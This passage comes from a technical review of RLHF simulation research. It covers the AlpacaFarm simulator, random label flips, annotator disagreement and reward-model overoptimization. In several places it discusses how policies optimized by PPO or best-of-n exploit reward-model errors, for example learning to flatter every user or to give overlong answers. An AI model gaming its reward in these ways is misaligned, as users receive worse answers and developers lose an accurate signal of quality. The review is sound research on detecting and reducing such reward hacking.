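Gao and colleagues also prove an approximate version for errors that stay within narrow limits. The fraction at the end is the share of any gain in score that is real. If quality and error have equal variance, the share is one half, so a response that scores 4 points above average is on average 2 points better. A larger error variance lowers the share but never makes it negative, so errors of this kind slow the improvement but don't reverse it.

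Other independent errors can reverse this result. The table compares a reward model with normally distributed errors to one that scores most responses without error but adds a huge bonus to one in 200, regardless of quality. Quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Responses drawn | Score of the answer, normal errors | Quality of the answer, normal errors | Quality of the answer, rare huge bonus |
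|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.1 |

With normal errors, the score overstates quality by more and more as n grows, but quality keeps rising. When the error is a rare bonus, about five of 1,000 responses get it. Quality then falls because best-of-n can only choose among those five, even though they aren't bad responses.

Label flips could lead to errors like the rare bonus, even though the flips are spread evenly. Suppose some responses open by flattering the user and raters reject flattery 70% of the time, but only 20 of the 10,000 training pairs compare a flattering response with a plain one. A majority of those 20 labels would favor flattery less than 2% of the time without flips, but about 13% of the time with 25% flips. A reward model that learned from such a majority would add a bonus to every flattering response,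 and PPO could then learn to flatter every user.

Thousands of pairs show whether raters like longer answers, so the reward model can learn that preference despite the flips. Far fewer pairs show where extra length stops helping. The flips should therefore do the most damage to what the reward model learns about rare features and exceptions, which strong optimization makes more common. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives a related explanation, that reward models memorize the wrong labels and the language model exploits the resulting errors. Dubois and colleagues did not report inspecting their reward models for either kind of mistake.

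Coste and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They trained five copies of a reward model on the same labels with different random seeds and measured how much the copies' scores differed. When 25% of the labels were flipped, the scores differed much more from the start. When PPO optimized the average score, the disagreement grew about 2.5 times during training, so the language model moved toward responses that the copies scored inconsistently. When the objective penalized disagreement, disagreement grew by only about 20%.

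This helps explain why averaging the copies' scores failed to prevent a best-of-n decline only when the labels contained flips. One copy's large overestimate can raise the average enough to select a bad response, but it doesn't affect the lowest of the five scores. A mistake like the one about flattery would probably appear in all five copies, since they were trained on the same labels, and taking the lowest score wouldn't correct it. Taking the lowest score did work, so much of the harmful error must have differed between copies. The flips seem to have left many scores poorly determined by the labels, so those scores varied from copy to copy.

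### Overoptimization without flips

Noise in the labels isn't necessary for overoptimization. Gao and colleagues' labels contained none, and quality still rose and then fell. They fitted a formula to the gold score for each optimization method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimized model's outputs have moved from the starting model's. For best-of-n, $d^2=\log n-(n-1)/n$. The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ the decline that eventually reverses them. Each method has its own values for both. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n reward formula using results up to $n=1{,}000$, then confirmed that it held up to $n=60{,}000$.

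They infer from the decline that well-behaved independent errors can't be the whole explanation. They attribute most of it to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization moves responses away from the text the reward model learned from. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better and apply the same rule to answers that are already too long. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, and more data also gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization.

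In this formula, best-of-n peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, so a curve that rises throughout an experiment may still peak at a larger $d$ than was tested. If a simulator's peak were just beyond 1,024 draws, $\alpha/\beta$ would have to fall by about 44% to move it to 16 draws, where AlpacaFarm's best-of-n did best. Flips could do this by making the early gains smaller, the later harm larger, or both, so they could make overoptimization appear in the experiment just by moving a peak that already existed.

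Coste and colleagues also found overoptimization in some runs without flips. They repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models, using a 1.4-billion-parameter language model, reward models of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and AlpacaFarm's seven-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human preferences, as the gold standard. With unflipped labels, however, they had trouble seeing the decline in best-of-n, and they added 25% flips "to highlight overoptimization" when they reproduced the earlier scaling results.

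The flips also increased the benefit of combining reward models. With best-of-n and the 44-million-parameter models, combining five copies improved the final gold score over a single copy by about 30% without flips and about 75% with them. In PPO with flips, a single reward model stopped overoptimizing only at a drift penalty of 0.2, which noticeably hurt performance. The two cautious ways of combining copies needed only 0.01.

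The three studies differ in several ways that affect where a decline appears.

| | Gao and colleagues | Coste and colleagues | AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the trained reward models | 3 million to 3 billion | 7 million to 1.3 billion | 7 billion |
| Source of the labels | 6-billion-parameter gold model | 7-billion-parameter gold model | Pool of 13 prompted annotators |
| Number of labels | Up to 90,000 | Up to 46,000 | 10,000 |
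| Most draws in best-of-n | 60,000 | 12,500 | 1,024 |
| Best-of-n decline without flips | Yes | In some runs | No |
| Best-of-n decline with 25% flips | Not tested | Yes | Yes |

Model size may explain much of the difference. A reward model with a few million parameters can't fully reproduce the judgment of one with billions, so optimization can exploit its errors even when no labels are flipped. AlpacaFarm's reward model was larger than any that the other two groups trained, which should delay the decline, and Dubois and colleagues stopped at far fewer draws. But AlpacaFarm also used fewer labels, which should bring the decline sooner, and the flips made those labels less informative. So flips were enough to cause a decline within 1,024 draws in AlpacaFarm's setting, but small reward models and long searches can cause one without them.

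A reward model trained on perfectly consistent human labels could still have errors for a policy to exploit, so the decline seen with human feedback doesn't prove that inconsistent labels caused it. AlpacaFarm's random flips may partly stand in for other faults in human-trained reward models. If so, a remedy aimed at random noise would look more effective in the simulator than it is with people.

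To test whether the flips cause overoptimization mainly by destroying information, a researcher could train one reward model on 10,000 labels with random flips and others on 1,800 and 2,500 unflipped labels from the same pool, then compare their best-of-n curves. If the curves turn down at about the same point, lost information is enough to explain the effect. If only the curve for the flipped labels turns down, the wrong labels do further harm, perhaps because the reward model memorizes them. The 2,500 unflipped labels would have cost $30 at AlpacaFarm's prices.

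### Why reward-model accuracy changes so little

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models on the results, starting from base models with 350 million to seven billion parameters. They report that performance was unaffected until 30% to 40% of the labels were flipped. This may seem inconsistent with AlpacaFarm, where flipping 25% of the labels changed the results so much.

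Their detailed figures are less reassuring. At a 30% flip rate, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. But guessing gets half of all pairs right, so a model with a peak accuracy of 70% would keep 71% of it even if it were reduced to guessing. For that model, keeping 95% would mean an accuracy of about 67%, a small loss. Keeping 79% would mean an accuracy of about 55%, losing about three quarters of its advantage over guessing. Most of the 16 combinations of dataset and base model kept more than 90%, so the overall finding holds, though with large exceptions.

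Random label flips can leave a reward model's accuracy mostly intact because accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. Shen and colleagues found that flips pushed the predicted preferences toward 50% but reversed few of them. On one dataset, calibration error, the average difference between a model's confidence and how often it was right, fell from 0.183 to 0.086 at a 30% flip rate. The reward models had been overconfident, and the noise lowered their confidence.

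The accuracy figure is also an average over many kinds of pair, and random flips lower accuracy more on some kinds than on others. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained a reward model with half of its labels made arbitrary, much as AlpacaFarm replaces half of its labels with coin tosses. The model still averaged 0.757 on RewardBench, a reward-model benchmark on which guessing scores about 0.5. Safety scores stayed high, but scores on reasoning and on difficult chat comparisons fell more. Im and Li saw a similar contrast when they trained Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of statements. Accuracy held up at higher flip rates on the set whose two kinds of statement were farther apart in the model's representations.

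Optimization affects hard cases as well as easy ones. Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's performance in its weakest categories often predicted training success better than its average performance did. Best-of-1024 keeps only the top-scoring response out of 1,024, so an error too rare to affect accuracy on ordinary pairs can determine most of the final answers.

Results after optimization do get worse with noisy labels. In Chowdhury and colleagues' experiment, a language model completed film reviews and a separate classifier scored how positive they were. PPO reached an average score of 0.99 with a reward model trained on clean labels and 0.78 with one trained on labels with 40% flips. Their corrected loss raised the score with flipped labels to 0.94. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that even 15% noise lowered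 the gold reward for every algorithm tested. Shen and colleagues did not optimize a language model against their reward models, so the contrast between stable accuracy and worse results after optimization comes from comparing separate experiments.

It is also unclear how well held-out tests predict overoptimization. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss, a measure of how well they predict held-out labels, are equally robust. Coste and colleagues found that small differences in validation loss between copies of the same reward model did not predict robustness. The copy with the highest loss was not overoptimized, while some copies with lower losses were. To find out whether a reward model will be overoptimized, researchers still have to optimize against it.

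### How 25% became a standard

Dubois and colleagues had chosen a 25% flip rate to produce a decline, but Coste and colleagues used it to represent how often human annotators disagree. Disagreement and flip rates differ because either rater's label can be flipped. Two raters who share the same underlying preference and each reverse it independently with probability $e$ disagree on $2e(1-e)$ of pairs. A 25% flip rate therefore gives 37.5% disagreement, and 25% disagreement requires a flip rate of about 15%. The 60% to 75% agreement that Coste and colleagues cite corresponds to flip rates from about 28% down to 15%, so 25% is toward the noisy end. They also tried 35%, and combining reward models still helped.

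Later papers kept the random flips but varied the rate. The 2025 paper on behavior-supported regularization used a rate of 15%. It lists the study by Gao and colleagues among those that trained on noisy labels, although that study added no noise to its labels. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) calls flipping a fixed share of randomly chosen pairs "a standard protocol" and uses it to represent human annotations that are noisy, subjective or contradictory.

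*PLC-DPO* (2026) tests flip rates of 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, and gives every method the same corrupted labels. Unlike a single rate, a range shows how quickly each method gets worse. But the flips come on top of whatever errors the original dataset contains, so the 0% condition isn't free of noise. If 20% of the original labels were already wrong, flipping a random 25% of all the labels would bring the total to 35%.

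Testing every method on uniform flips can also favor methods designed for them. Chowdhury and colleagues' corrected loss assumes that every label has the same chance of being reversed, which is how AlpacaFarm adds its noise. If people make more mistakes on some pairs than on others, the method could do very well in the simulator but help much less with human labels.

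## Whether human disagreement behaves like random flips

AlpacaFarm labels a random half of the training pairs by coin toss, regardless of the responses. Real raters may be less noisy than this, and their disagreements may cluster on certain pairs or favor one kind of response. If so, random flips could reproduce the human win-rate curve for the wrong reason and mislead a researcher who uses them to test a remedy.

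### How many flips would match the crowdworkers

If the pool split in the same proportion on every pair, as assumed in the earlier calculation, randomly flipping about 11% of its labels would raise its annotator variance from 0.26 to the crowdworkers' 0.35.

No real pool of annotators is divided to the same degree on every pair. Suppose, at the opposite extreme, that the annotators split evenly on 52% of pairs and agree completely on the other 48%. The variance is again 0.26. Flips don't change the variance on the split pairs, because those labels are already random, so reaching 0.35 takes about 15% flips instead of 11%.

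| Flip rate | Pool, equally divided on every pair | Pool, split on some pairs and unanimous on the rest | Single GPT-4 prompt, equally divided | Single GPT-4 prompt, split or unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 11% | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 17.5% | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 25% | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

Dubois and colleagues measured the variances without flips and the pool's 0.43 at 25%. The other figures come from the earlier formula.

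The earlier argument that human-level noise is too weak to cause overoptimization relied on there being no decline at a 17.5% flip rate. That argument holds only if Dubois and colleagues ran their flip-rate test on the pool. If they ran it on the single GPT-4 prompt, flipping 17.5% of the labels still left them more consistent than the crowdworkers' labels, and flipping 25% made them about as inconsistent. The decline would then begin close to the human level of noise, and inconsistency alone might explain the human result.

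Their paper doesn't state which annotator the test used. The pool seems more likely, since the test was meant to justify the flip rate of the training annotator, which uses the pool.

The table also shows that annotator variance is a poor indicator of where the disagreement lies. The two versions of the pool are very different, but their variances are always within about 0.02 of each other.

### Where people disagree

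Suppose only five training pairs contain a certain obvious mistake, such as an answer in the wrong language, and 98% of raters would reject it. The majority of the five labels will almost never favor the mistake. If each label has a 25% chance of being flipped at random, the majority will favor it about 11% of the time. Raters who disagreed only over close pairs could have the same average variance as the flipped labels without training the reward model to favor the mistake.

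Some texts are harder to label than others, for people and language models alike, so random flips can't explain all human disagreement. If they did, a text that divided two people would be no harder than any other for a third. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares 13 language models with human coders across 14 text-labeling studies, holding out one of three coders at a time. In the seven studies where coders agreed more reliably, the models matched the held-out coder about 89% of the time on clear texts and 66% on texts that divided people. The models also disagreed with one another more on the divisive texts, and most were more sensitive there to small changes in the prompt. These were classification tasks, and preferences between responses might behave differently.

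In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted the causes of disagreement in preference data into ten categories. Most disagreements came from factors such as underspecified tasks or response style. They contrast this finding with the usual assumption that disagreement is simple noise. An instruction like "Tell me something about alpacas" doesn't specify whether the user wants a sentence or an essay, so two careful raters can choose different responses and stand by their choices.

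Other disagreement comes from within one person, as AlpacaFarm's flips assume. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 students label 720 pairs from Anthropic's preference data. Two students judged each pair, once by comparing the responses and once by rating each response separately. The weighted kappa between a student's own choices in the two formats was 0.50, not much higher than the 0.40 between two students who compared the same responses. The pairs that caused strong disagreement also differed between formats, with an overlap score of only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets. Because a pair's ambiguity depends partly on the format, a simulator that adds noise only to "hard" pairs could also get the pattern wrong. However, rating and comparing are different tasks, so the experiment doesn't measure pure inconsistency.

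Preference datasets rarely contain repeat ratings of the same response by the same person, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found some in PRISM, where people scored chatbot responses from 1 to 100. They examined 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same response to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, meaning the person probably had no preference to report. In one, a person scored a chatbot's greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another 14 cases involved content that people could reasonably judge in several ways, such as a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which one person scored 87 and later 54.

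The greeting scores look much like random noise. All the inconsistencies on generic content like this fell into the non-attitude category, but those on value-laden content mostly fell into the other category. Ghafouri and colleagues selected these cases because they were inconsistent, so the counts don't show how often people contradict themselves. In a wider set of near-identical prompts and responses, the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of comparisons.

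### Flip rates that vary between pairs

Some researchers now let the flip rate depend on the pair. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, keep the usual flip formula but replace the fixed rate $e$ with $\varepsilon_x$, a rate for each pair:

$$\varepsilon_x=\sigma(\omega\cdot h(x)+\omega_0)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a rate between 0 and 1, and the features in $h(x)$ are the lengths of the responses, how improbable they are under the language model, and how far apart their implied rewards are. Training fits the weights $\omega$ and $\omega_0$ along with the language model. An easy pair might have a 90% preference and a 2% flip rate, which would give an 88% preference after flips, while a close pair with a 55% preference and a 40% flip rate would end up at 51%. A pair with an estimated flip rate of 50% has no effect on training, and above 50% the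 method can train toward the opposite label.

This is more realistic than a uniform rate, but it still assumes that raters have a true preference and that every flip is a mistake caused by outside factors, such as distraction. The features also don't indicate which of the two responses is longer, so the method can learn that raters make more errors on long responses but cannot directly represent errors that favor the longer response.

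Estimates of noise in human datasets vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels likely to be wrong, on five public datasets.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Share flagged as noisy |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language models | 6.1% |
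| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

A flagged label may still be correct, because the method judges each response on its own, and a good response that lost to an even better one can look mislabeled. This may partly explain the high rates for HH-RLHF and SHP, which record comparisons. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) lists an earlier estimate of 26.3% for SHP, little more than half the flagged rate. It lists 34.8% for WebGPT, a set of comparisons between answers to questions. AlpacaFarm's 25% is within the range of these estimates, but the range is so wide that almost any rate would be.

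A fairly cheap experiment could show whether overoptimization depends on which pairs receive the noise. A researcher could collect four unflipped labels per pair from the pool, which would have cost $480 in 2023, and toss coins only for the half of the pairs on which the pool is most divided. This would involve as many coin tosses as in AlpacaFarm. If best-of-n then stopped declining, the decline in the original simulator was probably caused by corrupted labels on easy pairs, and human disagreement over close pairs would be a less convincing explanation for the decline with people.

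### When raters lean the same way

Random flips average out over enough labels, but mistakes that many raters share do not. Suppose some training pairs contain a short, accurate answer and a longer one with an error, and careful raters would choose the accurate answer 65% of the time.

Flipping a random 25% of these labels lowers the accurate answer's share to 57.5%, which is still a majority. Suppose instead that a quarter of the labels change because hurried raters who would have chosen the accurate answer pick the longer one, which looks more thorough. These changes all go against the accurate answer, so its share falls to 40%.

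| Pairs of this kind | Chance that most labels favor the wrong answer, random flips | Chance that most labels favor the wrong answer, shared leaning |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 76% |
| 100 | 5% | 97% |
| 1,000 | Close to 0% | Close to 100% |

More labels make the reward model more likely to learn the right preference if raters disagree because of random flips, but more likely to learn the wrong one if they disagree because of a shared leaning. If raters divide in these proportions on every pair, annotator variance is nearly the same in both cases (0.48 with random flips and 0.47 with the leaning), so a researcher who matched a simulator to human variance could miss the shared leaning entirely.

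AlpacaFarm does include some shared leanings, because its simulated pool favors longer responses about as often as the crowdworkers do. But neither of its experiments can show whether such leanings do harm, because the crowdworkers who labeled the training pairs belong to the same group that rated the finished models. If they favor length in both tasks, a model that writes longer answers gets a higher win rate, so a constant leaning can't by itself explain why human win rates fell. The leaning would matter if the model's users wanted something different from what the raters rewarded. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares several groups of annotators and reports that they disagree a great deal on individual items, although a ranking of only a few systems can hide this disagreement.

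Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent annotators tended to give lower ratings in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. Annotators more consistent than the median gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the others. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Demographic and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so a developer could not easily screen for it in advance.

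Part of this gap may come from the rating scale. If careful raters score most of the prompts well above 50, someone who answers at random will give lower scores on average without being more tolerant of harm. Someone who gives every prompt 100 will also count as perfectly consistent. Comparisons between two responses are less affected, since random answers only pull a preference toward 50%. The result is good evidence that inconsistency can shift average harm ratings, but weaker evidence that inconsistent raters would lean toward one response in a comparison.

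Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that a richer noise model, with separate parameters for each annotator and item, could account for such patterns. They accept that the tools exist but argue that a response that reflects no preference needs different treatment from one that depends on the wording of the question. They do not settle whether filtering or reweighting annotators would produce better reward models.

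### Whether language models can reproduce the pattern

If human disagreement has a structure, a language model might reproduce it without added random flips. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot responses. The study used open models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. Its 60 setups varied the model's size, how it reasoned, whether the prompt contained examples, and how the researchers obtained a prediction. In half of the setups, the model stated what proportion of people would give each label. In the other half, the researchers sampled ten answers and counted the labels.

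In 95% of 120 matched comparisons, stating the proportion predicted more accurately than sampling which items would divide people. AlpacaFarm relies on sampling, so the variation it adds may not fall on the items where people disagree.

Even the better method predicted disagreement about preferences poorly. On 1,000 items from HelpSteer2, a set of human preferences for chatbot responses, the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was at most 0.23. Each item has only a few human labels, which makes the measure of human disagreement noisy, so even a perfect predictor's correlation would be below 1. Adding five worked examples to the prompt made the predicted proportions worse in all 15 matched comparisons on this dataset.

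Ni and colleagues also tested the models on 200 especially contested items, where the minority held between a third and half of the labels. The best prompted setup for HelpSteer2 was off by 18 percentage points on average on these items, while always guessing an even split would be off by at most 17. A coin toss therefore simulates raters better than any of these prompts on pairs already known to be contested, but the models are poor at identifying those pairs.

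Training on problems with a single checkable answer, such as mathematics, seemed to make models worse at simulating disagreement. On contested items from all five datasets, models trained this way beat their conventionally trained counterparts in only 18% of comparisons. Ni and colleagues read a sample of outputs and found that the reasoning models usually answered as if everyone would apply the annotation guidelines in the same way. A newer model that reasons better may therefore be worse at simulating annotators who disagree, although these models were from early 2025 and later ones could differ.

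Another approach gives the model a persona, a description of the person it should imitate. In *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 2 13B, a 2023 Meta model, personas based on the real annotators of two datasets. They ran each persona at temperatures from 0 to 0.8 and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha.

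| Dataset | Human annotators | Individual personas at temperature 0 | Individual personas at temperature 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets about Brexit, labeled for hate speech | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Conversations with chatbots, labeled for abuse | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Raising the model's temperature brought agreement down to the human level on one dataset but not on the other. Even where the amount of disagreement matched, the model's answers did not vary in the same way as those of the people its personas described. In the chatbot data, seven of the eight human annotators most resembled the same persona and the eighth resembled another, so the other six personas were not the closest match for any annotator. In the Brexit data, the persona of a Muslim migrant came closest to two annotators from the Western control group.

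Newer model judges can also miss disagreement that a persona introduces. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), people and three language models compared answers to coding requests from the point of view of a described user. With ordinary prompts, people agreed with each other 94% of the time and the models 91%. When the prompts were tailored to the user, agreement among people fell to 40%, while the models agreed every time. The human figure comes from only 24 comparisons, and the annotators found it hard to judge for someone whose technical preferences they didn't share.

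*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, concludes that persona variables explain only a small fraction of the variance and that language models' judgments show less disagreement than people's do. Mixing different models looks more promising, since the 13 models in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* disagreed most on the texts that divided people. This result favors AlpacaFarm's use of three underlying models over its many variations of prompt format. Using several models doesn't make the mixture diverse enough, however, since Dsouza and Kovatchev found that pre-trained models tended to agree with one another more than the human annotators in their study did.

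### What random flips are good enough for

Prompted models predict disagreement poorly, so flipping labels at random has advantages. It is free, needs no assumptions about personas, and adds a known amount of noise that other researchers can reproduce. The experimenter also keeps the unflipped labels and can check exactly how the noise affected the reward model, whereas nobody knows which human labels are mistakes.

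Uniform flips can also serve as a first screening test. Xu and colleagues cite *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* as finding that a 10% increase in flips can reduce win rate by 30%. A researcher can test several methods this way and drop those that fail even under unbiased noise, which is probably the easiest kind to tolerate.

A simulator does not always need to match people label by label. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues at Apple compared standard synthetic labels with crowdsourced human labels on three simulated movement tasks: standing, walking and running. Agents trained on the two sets of labels could perform similarly even when the labels did not agree closely. However, the synthetic labels were a good substitute only under some circumstances, and these tasks are much simpler than judging text.

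Uniform flips are least suitable for testing methods that look for unreliable labels. Xu and colleagues' method estimates the chance that a label has been flipped from features such as response length. AlpacaFarm adds flips independently of length and every other feature, so the method could gain little from using these features to predict them, even if it worked well on human labels. Random flips also can't test whether a method resists a bias that annotators share. To test this, a researcher would have to add errors in a chosen direction, for example by changing some labels only when the shorter response had won, and then rate the trained models with an annotator that lacks the bias.

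## Where training on simulated labels gave different results from training on human labels

In the ranking test, people rated only models that had been retrained on human labels. A developer might want to skip the retraining and release a model trained on simulated labels. Dubois and colleagues tested this shortcut by asking crowdworkers to rate PPO models trained on human labels and PPO models trained on simulated ones.

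| Model | Source of training labels | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Crowdworkers | 55% |
| Best-of-16 | Crowdworkers | 51% |
| PPO, step 30 | Single GPT-4 annotator | 50% |
| SFT 10k | None | 44% |
| PPO, step 40 | Training annotator (pool with 25% flips) | 43% |

The model trained on the noisy pool gained 10 points over the SFT model in simulation, but human raters liked it no better than the SFT model. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the model's true change with human raters was probably between −6 and +4 points. The model trained on GPT-4's labels gained 6 points with human raters, more than chance would explain, and finished 5 points behind the model trained on human labels.

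Dubois and colleagues conclude that simulator design involves a trade-off between faithfulness and performance, because more faithful simulators "train objectively worse models". They recommend the noisy pool for comparing methods and a single consistent annotator for training a model to release.

### Testing the trade-off

The evidence for this trade-off comes from two PPO models, each trained in a single run and stopped at a different step. The two label sources also differ in two ways. Unlike the single GPT-4 prompt, the pool uses ChatGPT and Davinci003 for 8 of its 13 annotators, and these models agree with people less often than GPT-4 does. The training annotator then flips a quarter of the pool's labels. Either difference could have lowered the human win rate.

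Training one more model on GPT-4 labels with flips and another on the pool's labels without flips would separate the effect of the flips from the effect of the pool. Dubois and colleagues had already trained both reward models for their best-of-n experiment, so they would have needed only two more PPO runs and about $484 of human ratings.

The simulated ratings suggest that the flips aren't the whole explanation. The evaluation annotator adds no flips, and it rated the pool-trained model 10 points above the SFT model. If the flips had ruined the reward model, this rating should have been poor too. PPO found answers that the pool preferred and people did not. The gain in simulated ratings was about 11 points larger than the gain in human ratings, a difference of more than three standard errors. The flips may still have contributed, for example by rewarding faults that people notice and the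 pool misses.

The human labels are also evidence against the general claim that greater faithfulness produces a worse model. A perfectly faithful simulator would produce labels just like the crowdworkers', and those labels trained the best model in the table, although they were much less consistent than GPT-4's. AlpacaFarm's training annotator reproduces the rise and fall of win rates seen with human labels, but its labels are noisier than human ones and favor somewhat different answers. The trade-off between faithfulness and model quality may be specific to simulators that get their noise from weaker models and random label flips.

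The pool may have penalized invented facts less than people did, but the few sample answers can't show this. When asked "Who made Berlin?", the SFT model replied that the German people did. The PPO model trained on simulated labels wrote a long history in which the Romans conquered the city and renamed it "Berlinium". The model trained on human labels also made things up, including a "Mayor Otto von Bismarck". Dubois and colleagues say it isn't clear whether either kind of training made answers more accurate.

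### The KL penalty and the length of answers

The strength of the KL penalty, set by the coefficient $\beta$, didn't transfer from simulation to training on human labels. PPO uses this penalty to limit how far the model drifts from the SFT model, as measured by KL divergence. This matters to researchers who plan to retrain on human labels but may hope to reuse the settings they found in simulation.

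Dubois and colleagues chose $\beta=0.02$ with human labels and $\beta=0.002$ with simulated ones. If training makes an answer 1,000 times more probable, the penalty is 0.14 points in the first case and 0.014 in the second.

They attribute the difference partly to the scale of the reward-model scores. In theory, the model that best balances reward against the penalty is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

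Only the ratio of $r$ to $\beta$ matters, so if one reward model's scores are spread ten times as widely as another's, a coefficient ten times as large gives the same result. By the earlier calculation, label flips halve the score gap for close pairs and shrink it by a factor of 2.6 for pairs with a 90% preference. That is well short of a factor of ten, and human labels are noisy as well. The rest of the difference may come from where training stopped, or from the tuning, which was meant to get stable runs on a tight computing budget and may not have found either optimum precisely.

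The answers also differed in length, but mainly with PPO. The SFT model's answers averaged 278 characters.

| Method | Characters per answer, human labels | Characters per answer, simulated labels |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 479 | 483 |
| Best-of-16 | 565 | 571 |
| Best-of-128 | 680 | 705 |
| Expert iteration, n = 128 | 525 | 528 |
| PPO, 80 steps | 624 | 863 |

Best-of-n and expert iteration produce text close to what the SFT model would write, so the close match in their rows suggests that the two reward models reward length about equally on such text. PPO moves further from the SFT model, and after 80 steps its answers were 38% longer with simulated labels than with human labels. If the two penalties had only corrected for scale, both runs should have drifted about equally far. Either the simulated run drifted further, or the two reward models score unfamiliar text differently.

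A researcher moving from simulated to human labels should therefore retune the KL coefficient, searching at least tenfold above and below the value used in simulation. Rescaling both reward models' scores to the same spread first would remove one known cause of the difference.

Stopping points carried over better, since PPO peaked after 40 to 80 steps with both kinds of label. But Dubois and colleagues had already retuned the penalty coefficient for human labels, and they note that the right coefficient depends on when training stops. Their result therefore doesn't support reusing both the coefficient and the step count from simulated training. The best n from simulated labels is a rough guide, but it is safer to reuse because best-of-n has no penalty to retune.

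Effect sizes are the least reliable part of the simulated results. PPO's simulated gain remained after retraining on human labels, but most of expert iteration's gain disappeared. Simulated gains are therefore more useful for choosing which methods to try with human labels than for predicting how much those methods will help.

### Later comparisons of human and model labels

Human labels don't always have the 5-point advantage over model labels that AlpacaFarm found with GPT-4. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), a Google study, compared the two sources on three tasks, with people judging the results. The human labels came from datasets released by OpenAI and Anthropic. The model labels came from Google's PaLM 2 Large, which judged each of the same pairs in both orders. The researchers averaged its probabilities to get a label such as "60% for the first response", and added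 no noise. They trained a reward model on each set of labels, then used it to train the smallest version of PaLM 2 by reinforcement learning.

Training on model labels gave better results than training on human labels on one of three tasks, avoiding harmful replies. People rated 88% of answers harmless when the model was trained on model labels, compared with 76% for human labels and 64% for the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. On the other two tasks, the two kinds of label gave similar results. People preferred the model trained on model labels to the SFT model 71% of the time on summarization and 63% on helpful dialogue, compared with 73% and 64% for the model trained on human labels. When people compared the two trained models directly on these tasks, neither had a statistically significant lead. Training on both kinds of label together did no better than training on human labels alone.

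Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, found that human labels had a larger advantage over GPT-4o's on one of two datasets. They trained a three-billion-parameter model with DPO on each type of label and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare the trained models with the SFT model. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the win rate against the SFT model was 55.7% with human labels and 49.2% with GPT-4o's. On TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts, the win rates were 60.2% and 59.2%.

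However, Xu and colleagues had altered these "human" labels. They trained a reward model on the original labels, then reversed every label it disagreed with, which was 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. Training on the original labels gave win rates of 51.0% on HH-RLHF and 59.4% on TL;DR. Each win rate was measured on about 4,000 test items, so a difference of less than about 2 points could be chance. Training on GPT-4o's labels was therefore not measurably worse than training on the original human labels on either dataset.

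| Study and task | Model labels | Original human labels | Corrected human labels | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, summarization | 71% | 73% | | People |
| Lee and colleagues, helpful dialogue | 63% | 64% | | People |
| Xu and colleagues, HH-RLHF | 49.2% | 51.0% | 55.7% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Xu and colleagues, TL;DR | 59.2% | 59.4% | 60.2% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |

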